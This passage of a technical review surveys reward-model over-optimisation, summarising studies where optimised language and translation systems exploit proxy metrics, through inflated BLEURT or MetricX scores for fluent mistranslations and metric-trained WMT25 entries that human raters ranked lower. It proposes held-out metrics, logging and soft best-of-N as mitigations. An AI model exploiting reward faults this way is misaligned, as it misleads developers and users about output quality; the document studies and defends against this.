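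Measuring a whole curve this way takes many human judgements, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters instead of people and defined its score as the true reward. They labelled pairs of answers from a language model, always marking the answer with the higher gold score as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter generator against each proxy, either by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and measured the gold score as optimisation increased.

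With the gold score set to zero at the start, these curves fitted the results:

best-of-N: R(d) = d · (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy and the method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N form using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it then predicted results well up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The reinforcement learning form can't be right near d = 0, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated worse, or needed another constant.

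Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks. For best-of-N,

α − 2β·d = 0, so d = α/2β, and the gain there is α²/4β

For reinforcement learning,

α − β·log d − β = 0, so d = exp(α/β − 1), and the gain there is β·d

The best-of-N curve returns to zero at twice the value of d at its peak, which is four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the KL divergence at its peak.

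Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-N. The gain peaks at 1 when d = 2 (4 nats), which takes about 150 candidates. Halving β doubles the maximum gain but moves the peak to 16 nats, which takes about 24 million candidates. A more robust proxy can therefore be well worth having even if nobody generates enough candidates to reach its peak.

Gao and colleagues link α and β to two kinds of error. Independent noise, as in the last section's example with normal errors, lowers α but never causes a decline by itself. They attribute the decline, and so β, mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy trained only on cases where longer answers were better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

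### KL divergence can't compare methods

Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N, both for its gold score to peak and for it to decline. Training can change a generator in many ways unrelated to the reward, such as which of two equally good phrasings it uses, and all of them add to the KL divergence. A small change that targets the reward can affect it a lot while adding very little KL divergence. Gao and colleagues therefore advise against using KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise. When they plotted gold scores against proxy scores instead, the two methods looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

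Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, found a similar inefficiency in DPO. They compared it with the reweighting of the same candidates that raises the proxy reward most for a given KL divergence. At about 0.04 nats, DPO achieved only half as much gain as this reweighting on a second reward model not used in training.

In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning runs, the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without a KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

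### Larger proxies and more data

Larger proxies gave higher gold scores. For best-of-N, α and β both changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use one α for every proxy and explain the differences between them by a β that shrank as the proxy grew.

The size of the generator mattered less. A generator with 6 billion parameters started with better answers than the 1.2-billion one and gained less from optimisation, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports that, across 16 configurations, the highest gold rating rose with the size of both the generator and the judge. It cautions against treating this as a general law, partly because the same learned evaluator selected and scored the checkpoints.

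More training data also made proxies more robust, but only above a threshold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's preferences barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Going over the same comparisons four times lowered it only to 0.684, while training on 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655.

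If developers collect fresh labels during training, the reinforcement learning curve gives an estimate of the benefit. Suppose they divide a total distance d into k rounds and train a new proxy for each. If α and β stay the same and the distances add up, each round gains (d/k) · (α − β·log(d/k)), and the total is

R = d · (α − β·log d + β·log k)

The extra gain from k rounds over a single round is β·d·log k. This gain offsets part of the decline but not the effect of noise on α. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from their curve and did not test it. The formula must fail for very large k, because each round then covers a very short distance, where the curve doesn't hold.

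### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO and similar methods over-optimise even though they train directly on preference pairs and have no separate proxy whose score could rise too far. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained Pythia language models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. They used DPO, IPO and a SLiC margin loss, each with seven values of the constant that controls how far the model moves from the original. They measured the true reward on 256 posts, as the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset.

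For all three methods, the win rate generally rose and then fell as KL divergence increased. When the constant allowed large changes, performance was often best after a quarter of a pass through the data. Developers who train for a full pass and test only the final model could miss the best version.

The curve d · (α − β·log d) fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues found for best-of-N, fitted about as well as the first curve. The data therefore confirm that win rates rise and then fall, but they don't determine the exact form of the curve.

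The 1-billion model moved furthest from the original and began to decline almost at once. The 6.9-billion model held up better, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. This seems to contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that generator size hardly affected over-optimisation. A likely explanation is that in DPO a larger generator is also a larger proxy reward model, because the loss treats the change in an output's log-probability as its reward.

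Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to how little the preference data constrain the model. Their simplest example has three possible answers and two comparisons, one preferring the first answer to the second and one the reverse. DPO's loss is lowest whenever the first two answers are equally likely. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0, 0 and 1, which put all the probability on the third answer, even though it is in neither comparison. Likelihood displacement can move a real model towards this second solution.

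Within each model size, neither the loss nor the accuracy on preference pairs was clearly related to the win rate, so training statistics are of little use for detecting over-optimisation. Correcting for length didn't prevent the decline. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which methods that train on fresh outputs also over-optimised, but methods that use fixed data deteriorated more.

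### How much gain the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one, in which the attainable gain grows as the square root of either the KL budget or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

In their model, the true rewards of all possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response suits a given prompt with probability p. The developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move at most K nats from the original generator. Then

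gain ≤ σ · √( 2 · min( K, log(1 + 2pM) ) )

The proof has two halves. The first uses a general inequality: the average of any quantity f after optimisation is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the original average of e^f. Let f be t times the reward's distance above its mean, for some positive t. For a normal reward, that logarithm is at most t²σ²/2, so

t · gain ≤ K + t²σ²/2

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives gain ≤ σ·√(2K). For best-of-ten, with K = 1.40, the limit is 1.67σ. Picking with a perfect metric gains 1.54σ, so the limit is fairly tight here.

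The data also limit how much developers can gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and contain no information about any others, so choosing a response outside the comparisons gains nothing on average. At most about 2pM of the compared responses suit a particular prompt. Even if developers knew the exact rewards of these, their average gain would be no more than the average of the highest of about 2pM normal draws, which is at most σ·√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

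Aouad and colleagues also show that developers can come within a factor of about √2 of the limit when K and M are large, even with noisy labels. To do so, they take about √(2M) responses, compare every pair to learn the complete ranking, and choose the highest-ranked suitable response.

The formula levels off but never falls. The proof of attainability uses an ideal proxy, which gives each response its expected true reward given the data. Optimising this proxy too hard wastes computation but does not lower the expected true reward. A real proxy lacks this guarantee, so the theory explains how much gain is possible but not why true reward declines after the peak.

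To test the effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They increased the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each. Then they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192. These are the shares of variance (R²) that four formulas explain for the smallest proxy:

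| Gain grows in a straight line with | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 | 0.951 |
| log M | 0.990 | 0.954 |
| √M | 0.803 | 0.775 |
| M | 0.571 | 0.537 |

The noise changed about a third of the labels. When an idealised form of reinforcement learning replaced best-of-N, the square-root-logarithmic formula had an R² of 0.947 to 0.992 across all proxy sizes.

The test clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. It distinguishes √(log M) from log M much less clearly, because the two are almost linear functions of each other over this range. With exact labels, √(log M) fit significantly better for the two larger proxies but not for the smallest. The gains are somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the gold reward itself to find the best N.

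In the pure form of the law, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the attainable gain by only about 40%, because √(log 300,000 / log 600) is 1.40. Another 500-fold increase would raise it by another 22%. The fitted lines also include a constant, so measured gains may not follow these ratios exactly.

The law also suggests how far to optimise. Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about log(pM). For best-of-N, KL divergence is roughly log N − 1, so this budget allows about ten times as many candidates when there are ten times as many comparisons.

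The smooth growth from 600 comparisons is hard to reconcile with Gao and colleagues' threshold of 2,000. Newer pretrained models may need fewer examples to learn which responses the gold model scores higher. Gao and colleagues suspected that part of their threshold result was specific to their set-up.

If the law held for translation metrics, doubling the roughly 430,000 ratings behind BLEURT-20 would raise the attainable gain by less than 3%. This estimate is rough because the law is stated for comparisons, not ratings. The law also describes adding more data of the same kind. A few thousand ratings of fluent sentences on the wrong subject might improve BLEURT much more, because they would address the fault that produced the hotel reviews.

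### One proxy, several outcomes

The amount of optimisation and the quality of the proxy still don't determine the true reward, because methods differ in which outputs they favour. Wahi illustrates this with a generator that has only five possible outputs and two faulty proxies:

| Output | Original probability | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
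| 2 | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A overrates two rare outputs, and proxy B overrates the most common one. Wahi optimises each proxy in three ways. A stand-in for training the weights multiplies each output's probability by exp(λ · proxy reward), with λ rising to 20. Selection is best-of-N, with N up to 4,096. A stand-in for rewriting the prompt can only shift probability along the list, towards output 5 or towards output 1, and only to a limited extent. The true reward starts at 0.31 and ends at these values:

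| Method | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 0.40, after a peak of 0.67 | 0.09 |
| Selection | 0.10, after a peak of 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Prompt | 0.60 | 0.04 |

With proxy A, the limit on the prompt keeps it from concentrating on output 5, so it ends with the highest true reward. With proxy B, the same limit offers almost no protection because the overrated output is already common.

The methods also differ in true reward when their proxy reward and KL divergence are about the same, so monitoring only those two measures would not reveal the difference. With proxy A, all three methods can reach a proxy reward of about 0.79 at a KL divergence of about 1.2 nats. The true rewards at that point, calculated from Wahi's numbers, are 0.68 for selection, 0.67 for weights and 0.60 for the prompt. The prompt does worse because it has already moved more probability to output 5.

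A larger KL divergence need not mean more exploitation either. In another of Wahi's examples, three outputs are equally likely and worthless, and the proxy scores one of them 1 too high, so the average error is 0.33. A shift of 0.28 nats that makes this output less likely lowers the average error to 0.15, while a shift of 0.013 nats that makes it more likely raises the error to 0.40.

KL divergence limits the damage when the proxy's errors lie within a range of width M, because the average error can then change by at most M·√(KL/2). This bound is useful at 0.02 nats, where it is a tenth of the range, but it guarantees very little at 1.40 nats, the value for best-of-ten, where it is 84% of the range.

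These calculations use invented numbers and a simple shift that real prompts don't follow, but they still show that no method is always the safest.

### What simulated rewards can't show about people

A gold reward model makes thousands of measurements practical, but its score is the true reward only because the experiment defines it that way. One question in Gao and colleagues' experiments was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With ten candidates, the proxy picked "A sponge", the usual answer, which the gold model scored at 0.48. With 30,000 candidates, the proxy picked a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles. The gold model scored this at 0.55, so the experiment counted the worse answer as an improvement.

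Mistakes that the gold model and the proxy share do not appear as over-optimisation in such an experiment. Gao and colleagues' two models had the same architecture, which makes shared mistakes more likely. They also point out that human labels can differ from what people want, for example when a rater prefers an answer that only looks right. Their simulation leaves out this source of over-optimisation.

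Simulated raters can also be too consistent. *AlpacaFarm* (2023) used language models to imitate human raters and tested best-of-N with reward models trained on their labels. Over-optimisation appeared when the experimenters flipped 25% of the labels at random, but not when they flipped 17.5% or fewer. Gao and colleagues saw over-optimisation without label noise, so noise isn't necessary, but the point where a simulated curve turns down evidently depends on how the experimenters model people.

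Choi and colleagues come closest to measuring the curve with real ratings. For small amounts of optimisation, they prove that the gain is approximately A·d + B·d², which has the same form as Gao and colleagues' best-of-N curve. The first constant is

A = √2 · (correlation of proxy and true reward) · (standard deviation of true reward)

When the correlation is perfect, the first term equals Aouad and colleagues' limit of σ·√(2K). The second constant depends on the quality of the outputs with extreme proxy scores, which the correlation doesn't measure.

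They tested the formula on several sets of human ratings, including ratings of translations from WMT. They used one rater's scores as the proxy and the other raters' scores as the true reward. They estimated A and B from 30% of the translations, then predicted the gain from shifting probability towards high-scoring translations among the rest. At 0.10 nats, the average gain was 0.85 rating points. The average prediction error was 0.08 points with the full formula and 0.13 with only its first term.

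This supports the start of the curve, but 0.10 nats is very little optimisation, since even choosing between two candidates takes about 0.19. Also, the raters had scored existing translations, so the test included no outputs from a system trained to score well on the proxy.

Stiennon and colleagues found that the rise and fall also happens with human judges. The simulations can't show where the peak lies for a particular metric and task, and the translation studies didn't measure it. Detecting a coverage difference like Shu and colleagues' requires about 860 items per comparison, so a curve with ten points would need about 8,600.

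## Checking a higher score with other metrics and with human raters

Human evaluation is laborious, so developers usually check an optimised system with automatic metrics first and use human raters at the end, if at all. The metric they optimised can't serve as the check, because its errors influenced which outputs the system chose.

In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2022) sampled 1,000 translations of each sentence from a small English–German system and picked one by MBR decoding with BLEURT. The average BLEURT score against a human reference was 70.5, up from 69.7 with beam search. But professional translators, rating on a scale from 0 to 6, scored the BLEURT picks lower, at 3.55 compared with 4.31 for beam search.

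### When a second metric agrees with the first

A second metric helps only if its errors differ from those of the first. Freitag and colleagues also tried the 2020 and 2021 versions of COMET-QE, a quality estimation (QE) metric that scores a translation without a reference. With each version, they returned the highest-scoring translation from a larger system's samples.

| Output | COMET-QE 2020 | COMET-QE 2021 | BLEURT v0.1 | BLEU | Raters (0–6) |
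|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 36.0 | 10.9 | 26.8 | 34.3 | 4.47 |
| MBR with BLEURT v0.2 | 43.4 | 10.8 | 43.9 | 25.4 | 4.67 |
| Highest COMET-QE 2020 score | 60.6 | 11.9 | 10.2 | 20.1 | 4.05 |
| Highest COMET-QE 2021 score | 43.5 | 12.8 | −12.4 | 15.2 | 3.44 |

Each version of COMET-QE scored the translations chosen with the other version above beam search output, but the raters judged both sets worse. Some of the translations were unrelated to the source sentence. BLEURT v0.1 would have revealed the problem, and so would BLEU, but BLEU also fell by nine points for the translations chosen with BLEURT, which the raters liked best.

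Freitag and colleagues suggest that MBR has a safeguard that picking the highest QE score lacks. MBR compares the samples with one another, so a translation unlike the rest scores badly.

Like two versions of one metric, metrics with different names can share faults if they learned from the same ratings or started from the same pretrained network. Metrics can also share a bias because of how researchers choose them. The usual criterion is agreement with human raters on WMT data, and *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) finds that the standard test favours adequacy over fluency. Metrics that also favour adequacy rank higher, so the successful ones tend to share this bias even if they have little else in common.

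### Higher scores that raters did not confirm

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) measured how this affects selection, using newer metrics and a much stronger generator. They use the term "metric bias" for gains that appear on the optimised metric and related metrics but not in human ratings.

They sampled 128 translations of each source segment from Gemini 1.0 Pro, a general-purpose language model from Google, and selected among them using many metrics, including BLEURT, both individually and in combination. They used MBR decoding for metrics that need a reference and picked the highest-scoring candidate for QE metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

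Other metrics seemed to confirm the gains. For example, translations chosen using MetricX-QE, the reference-free version of MetricX, scored better than greedy decoding on MetricX, two sizes of XCOMET (a newer relative of COMET) and three versions of CometKiwi.

Kovacs and colleagues then had raters mark every error in the translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. The method, called MQM, gives each error a category and a severity. A minor error usually costs 1 point and a major one 5, so lower totals are better. The same rater judged all the translations of a segment, which keeps differences in strictness out of the comparison. These are the average error scores over the six pairs:

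| Selection | Total | Accuracy | Fluency | Style, terminology and other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.52 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
| Human reference | 1.80 | 0.94 | 0.38 | 0.48 |
| MetricX (MBR) | 1.59 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| MetricX-QE | 1.77 | 1.06 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| MetricX-QE, then MetricX | 1.53 | 0.95 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Rank-averaged ensemble | 1.27 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

Translations selected with MetricX-QE were significantly worse than those from greedy decoding, so all six confirming metrics had ranked the two incorrectly. Selecting with either single metric reduced style and terminology errors but added more accuracy errors. This trade-off was largest in Chinese–English, where selecting with MetricX cut fluency errors from 0.42 to 0.28 but raised accuracy errors from 1.72 to 2.57.

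In one Chinese sentence, a seller says that an item hasn't shipped yet but can go out in the afternoon. Selecting with either MetricX or XCOMET-XXL gave a fluent translation that says the seller doesn't have the item in stock. The rater gave it 10 penalty points for inaccuracy. CometKiwi and COMET-22 both scored it below the greedy translation.

Kovacs and colleagues suggest that MBR with MetricX favours such mistakes because it compares candidates with one another without using the source. A fluent error that many candidates share will then score well. This can't be the whole explanation, because MetricX-QE uses the source and did worse.

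### Why the ensemble did better

The rank-averaged ensemble ranks the candidates by each metric separately and returns the one with the best average rank. It made about a sixth fewer errors than greedy decoding, a highly significant difference, and it had the lower error score in all six pairs:

| Language pair | Greedy | MetricX | MetricX-QE | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–German | 2.22 | 2.38 | 2.32 | 1.89 |
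| Chinese–English | 2.56 | 3.15 | 3.05 | 2.49 |
| English–Swahili | 1.03 | 1.08 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| English–Hausa | 1.02 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.85 |
| English–Hindi | 0.95 | 0.70 | 1.09 | 0.78 |
| English–Malayalam | 1.74 | 1.70 | 2.60 | 1.31 |

Taken one pair at a time, the ensemble's advantage was significant only for Swahili and Malayalam.

Kovacs and colleagues think that the metrics in the ensemble have different faults and so correct one another, as COMET did for BLEURT in Yan and colleagues' combined reward. The result for MetricX-QE combined with MetricX supports this. That pair scored 1.53, no better than greedy decoding, presumably because the two metrics are too closely related to correct each other. Leaving out the metrics that count matching strings made little difference; the total was 1.28.

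This ensemble contained no version of XCOMET or CometKiwi, whose licences restrict commercial use. Those two families could therefore serve as held-out metrics for evaluating similar ensembles that also left out string matching. They scored the ensembles' picks above those of any individual metric outside the two families. This ranking of ensembles over individual metrics was correct according to the human raters, although the same two families had wrongly scored MetricX-QE's picks above greedy decoding.

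Raters did not judge translations chosen by BLEURT, so Kovacs and colleagues checked how well BLEURT agreed with the raters on the translations they had judged, using the 128 candidates as references. Kendall's τ averaged 0.16 over the six pairs, the same as for MetricX, so BLEURT ordered about 58% of pairs of translations correctly, ignoring ties. Kovacs and colleagues therefore doubt that another metric would have done much better on its own. They warn that the simulation is imperfect because these translations had already been chosen in earlier selections.

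### Why BLEURT won in 2022

Freitag and colleagues' main experiment had the opposite result. With their larger English–German system, MBR with BLEURT v0.2 reduced the MQM error score from 2.03 to 1.66, and MBR with v0.1 reduced it to 1.57. Both improvements were significant. For German–English, v0.2 reduced the score from 0.35 to 0.27, but this improvement was not significant.

The rating method probably doesn't explain the disagreement. Both studies used MQM, and Freitag worked on both. The systems were very different, though:

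| | Freitag and colleagues | Kovacs and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | Translation model, 375 million parameters | Gemini 1.0 Pro |
| Candidates | 1,000 | 128 |
| Baseline | Beam search | Greedy decoding |
| English–German errors: baseline | 2.03 | 2.22 |
| English–German errors: human translation | 0.39 | 2.52 |
| English–German errors: best single metric | 1.57 (BLEURT v0.1) | 2.07 (COMET-22) |

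The texts differed, so scores aren't comparable between the two columns. Within each column, the human translation gives an idea of how much the baseline could improve. The baseline made about five times as many errors as the human translator in 2022, and slightly fewer errors than the human translator in 2024.

Kovacs and colleagues propose that earlier gains came from fluency and style, which newer language models already handle well, leaving only the harm from metric bias. Freitag and colleagues' counts of major errors partly support this. In the four categories they list for English–German, BLEURT removed 96 major errors, of which 73 concerned terminology or awkward style. The other 23 were mistranslations and omissions, so accuracy also improved, whereas single-metric selection with Gemini did not improve it.

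A stronger generator can also make selection more useful. In Freitag and colleagues' experiments, selecting with BLEURT helped the 375-million-parameter system but harmed the 93-million-parameter one. The smaller system may have produced too many bad candidates for BLEURT to handle. Selection with one metric may therefore help mainly when most candidates are sound but the generator's first choice still has many faults. Neither study tests this directly.

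The choice of BLEURT may also have affected the result. For v0.2, its developers added random sentence pairs to the training data to make it better at recognising very bad translations, which are common among 1,000 unfiltered samples. Nobody has had human raters judge BLEURT's picks from a modern language model.

### Metric-tuned systems at WMT25

Many systems in the 2025 WMT contest had used metrics in training or selection. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports an automatic and a human ranking for 16 language pairs. For most pairs, the automatic ranking combined five scores: MetricX-24, XCOMET-XL, CometKiwi-XL, and ratings by GPT-4.1 and Command A, two language models given the same prompt.

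Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked first on the automatic scores in 15 of the 16 language pairs. It was trained using GRPO, with XCOMET-XXL and ratings by another language model, DeepSeek-V3, as rewards. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* (2025) also describes this method. Three of the five automatic scores were similar to these rewards, though none was identical. XCOMET-XL is a smaller version of XCOMET-XXL, and the two language-model ratings resemble those from DeepSeek-V3.

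For most language pairs, human annotators marked errors and then scored each passage from 0 to 100. These are some of the human results for pairs where automatic metrics had ranked Shy-hunyuan-MT first. A range of places means that the system was statistically too close to its neighbours to separate.

| Language pair | Place with raters | Its score | Best machine translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–Italian | 1–4 | 78.7 | 79.4 |
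| English–Czech | 2 | 87.1 | 88.7 |
| English–Icelandic | 5 | 63.2 | 77.6 |
| English–Japanese | 8–12 | 79.9 | 85.8 |
| English–Egyptian Arabic | 11–16 | 3.2 | 77.0 |

It shared first place in only two of the 15 language pairs, Italian and Korean. The warning in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* about systems that use metrics to select translations evidently also applies to systems trained on metrics. Kocmi and colleagues saw similar drops for other systems, at least some of which had used metrics in training or selection.

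Although the metrics overrated Shy-hunyuan-MT, it was still a good system. In ten language pairs it was the best of the entries limited to open models with at most 20 billion parameters. The contest didn't include a version of the system without metric training, so the results can't show how much of the drop that training caused. For Maasai, the automatic ranking used only chrF++, a string-matching score that was not among the rewards, and Shy-hunyuan-MT still came first in that ranking and sixth with the raters.

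Translation into Egyptian Arabic shows a different kind of failure. Systems often wrote Modern Standard Arabic instead of the dialect. Kocmi and colleagues expect QE metrics to overlook this error because the metrics usually receive no information about the target language, and combining five metrics does not help if all five overlook it. Of the systems they judged for this language pair, human raters gave the four with the best automatic results less than 4 out of 100 each. They gave GPT-4.1 77.0, although its automatic result was worse.

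Other systems that used metrics did rank first with human raters. Algharb, which combined preference training with MBR and QE selection, came first in English–Chinese, ahead of Shy-hunyuan-MT. In English–Ukrainian, it shared first place with Gemini 2.5 Pro and with Wenyiil, which also used both kinds of selection.

WMT also used automatic scores to choose which systems the raters saw, because there were too many to judge them all. A good system with poor metric scores could therefore miss human evaluation. For 2026, WMT planned to have people evaluate every submitted system except obviously bad outliers, and to make the evaluation contrastive.

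### What to hold out and what to log

Anyone training on BLEURT should choose the checking metrics before training starts and not use them in the reward, to choose a version, or in any later selection step. A reasonable set would be chrF for string matching, a QE metric that reads the source, and a language model prompted to look for errors of meaning. COMET is less useful because, like BLEURT, it was trained on WMT ratings. If the reward includes a language model's rating, the check should use a different prompt as well as a different model. Shy-hunyuan-MT's results suggest that replacing DeepSeek-V3 with GPT-4.1 under a similar prompt is not enough.

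Each validation run should log the reward, the KL divergence and every held-out metric separately, because an average can hide a loss of accuracy behind a gain in style. In the successor to Hunyuan-MT, described in *HY-MT1.5 Technical Report* (2025), the reward is the sum of a language model's scores for accuracy, fluency, consistency and cultural appropriateness. Plotting the four scores separately would show early on if accuracy was falling while another score rose.

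Repetition needs a separate check. *Hunyuan-MT Technical Report* notes that models tend to produce repetitive text late in reinforcement learning, which can end in collapse. The entropy of the outputs, which exposed the German hotel reviews, detects sentences that recur across different sources. Ignoring capital letters and collapsing repeated words before computing it makes near-copies count as the same output. Counting recurring phrases within each output detects repetition inside a single output.

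Two more checks that take little compute are the share of outputs in the wrong language and the share that copy the source. Kocmi and colleagues flagged a system for a language pair when a language identifier rejected more than 10% of its outputs. However, the identifier often mislabelled Serbian in Latin script as Croatian or Bosnian.

Someone should also read the sentences on which the reward rose most while the held-out metrics fell. They are useful for finding faults, but like the 40 that Shu and colleagues examined, they can't show average quality. Disagreement between metrics is not in itself a cause for concern, since in the WMT25 data the five metrics' rankings of a translated paragraph differed by at least six tenths of the scale in 24% of cases.

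### How many human comparisons a gap needs

The number depends on the smallest difference worth detecting, δ, and on how much the difference between the two systems varies from one segment to the next. If s is the standard deviation of that difference, an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 5% level takes about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · s² / δ² ≈ 7.8 · s² / δ²

Kovacs and colleagues don't report s, but their significance tests allow an estimate. The difference of 0.25 between MetricX-QE and greedy decoding, over roughly 2,400 segments, had a p-value below 0.01 but not below 0.001. That requires an s between about 3.7 and 4.7 MQM points. With s = 4, detecting a gain of 0.25, the size of the ensemble's, takes

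n ≈ 7.8 · 16 / 0.0625 ≈ 2,000 segments

Raters have to mark both systems' translations of each segment, which makes 4,000 annotations. WMT25's annotators typically needed about 80 seconds per passage, so the work would take around 90 hours. If raters only say which translation is better, the same formula applies, with a win counted as 1, a tie as 0 and a loss as −1.

A study with 400 segments will usually detect only differences of 0.56 or more. About half the time, it would miss the improvement of 0.37 that Freitag and colleagues found, so the results for single language pairs in the 2024 study don't strongly contradict theirs. The average over all six pairs does, because MetricX scored 0.07 worse than greedy decoding, with a margin of error of about 0.16, which is too small to be consistent with a gain of 0.37.

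A large sample doesn't correct careless rating. Correlation between WMT25 annotators on the same passages ranged from 0.17 for Maasai to 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic, and was only 0.28 for Japanese. In Serbian, some annotators marked every word as wrong because it was in Latin script, while others hardly lowered the score. The same rater should therefore judge both versions of a segment without knowing which is which, and written instructions should settle questions like script and dialect beforehand.

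### When to stop training

Training should stop when the reward keeps rising but the held-out metrics have levelled off or fallen over several validations, or as soon as repeated outputs become clearly more common. A fall in BLEU or chrF alone is not a good reason to stop, because raters in a study by Freitag and colleagues preferred translations that scored nine BLEU points lower.

Developers should save versions throughout the run, not just the one with the highest reward. Raters can then compare the original system with the version at which the held-out metrics peaked. Developers should ideally fix the choice of version and the number of segments in advance. Trying many versions on the same raters and reporting the winner would bring back the winner's curse in the human scores. If the deployed system will also pick among candidates, the raters should judge its final picks at the planned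 N, and the tail audit can show whether a smaller N would be safer.

If the comparison ends in a tie and the margin of error excludes any gain worth having, the original system is the safer choice. If the margin is too wide to exclude such a gain, the developers need to compare more segments, and a higher BLEURT score is not a substitute.

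## Limiting over-optimisation: cautious selection, combined rewards and repaired rewards

Stopping optimisation earlier takes no extra work, but it gives up any improvement the reward could still have produced. Developers who want that improvement can choose less greedily among the candidates, combine several rewards, or repair the faults in their existing reward.

### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N generates N candidates and picks one at random, with better odds for higher scores. If P(Y) is the proxy reward, the probability of picking candidate Yᵢ is

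exp(λ · P(Yᵢ)) / Σ exp(λ · P(Yⱼ)), with the sum over all N candidates

At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely to be chosen, so the result is an ordinary output of the generator. As λ grows, the method approaches best-of-N. At moderate values, the other candidates keep some of the probability even when one is overrated.

In the earlier example, the metric ranks outputs perfectly except for its top 5%, which are worthless, and best-of-50 has an expected true reward of 0.07. If the scores are percentiles, soft selection among 50 candidates with λ = 4.6 raises this to about 0.59. That is still slightly below the 0.62 of best-of-4, which needs far fewer candidates. Soft selection sometimes returns poor outputs that the metric correctly scored low.

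The difficulty lies in choosing λ. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* presents an algorithm for this, HedgeTune, which starts from a sample of outputs with both proxy and true rewards and converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. A small increase in λ changes the expected true reward at a rate equal to the covariance between true reward and percentile, taken over the outputs that soft selection would return. A positive covariance means that a larger λ would help, and a negative one means that it would hurt, so HedgeTune looks for the λ where the covariance is zero. For best-of-N it solves

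∫₀¹ Q(u) · (1 + N · ln u) · u^(N−1) du = 0

where Q(u) is again the mean true reward at quantile u. In the example the solution is N = 3.94, which rounds to the correct answer of 4.

HedgeTune needs true rewards. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them once, from a language model acting as judge or from a reward model that needs too much compute for everyday use. HedgeTune then finds where those ratings peak, which may not be where human ratings peak. It also assumes there is only one peak.

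In one test, Khalaf and colleagues took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the proxy misleading for the top 5%. With a well-chosen λ, soft selection achieved about 10% more true reward than best-of-N with roughly 50 or more candidates. They also trained small proxies on a gold reward model's preferences, in some runs with a quarter of the labels wrong. Soft selection reached the peak gold reward and avoided the decline after it. Where the proxy was misleading at every level, the best λ was 0, which means not using the proxy at all.

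### A test on robots

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tried soft selection on a simulated robot arm. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposes N short movements. A physics simulator predicts the outcome of each one and scores it for safety and progress. The researchers deliberately put errors into the scoring simulator and counted how often the robot finished its task without breaking a safety rule, over 60 tasks with ten attempts each:

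| Error in the scoring simulator | No selection | Best-of-75 | Best soft setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arm responds too weakly | 43.8% | 48.7% | 53.0% |
| Arm responds too strongly | 43.8% | 47.8% | 52.2% |
| Noise in object positions | 43.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |

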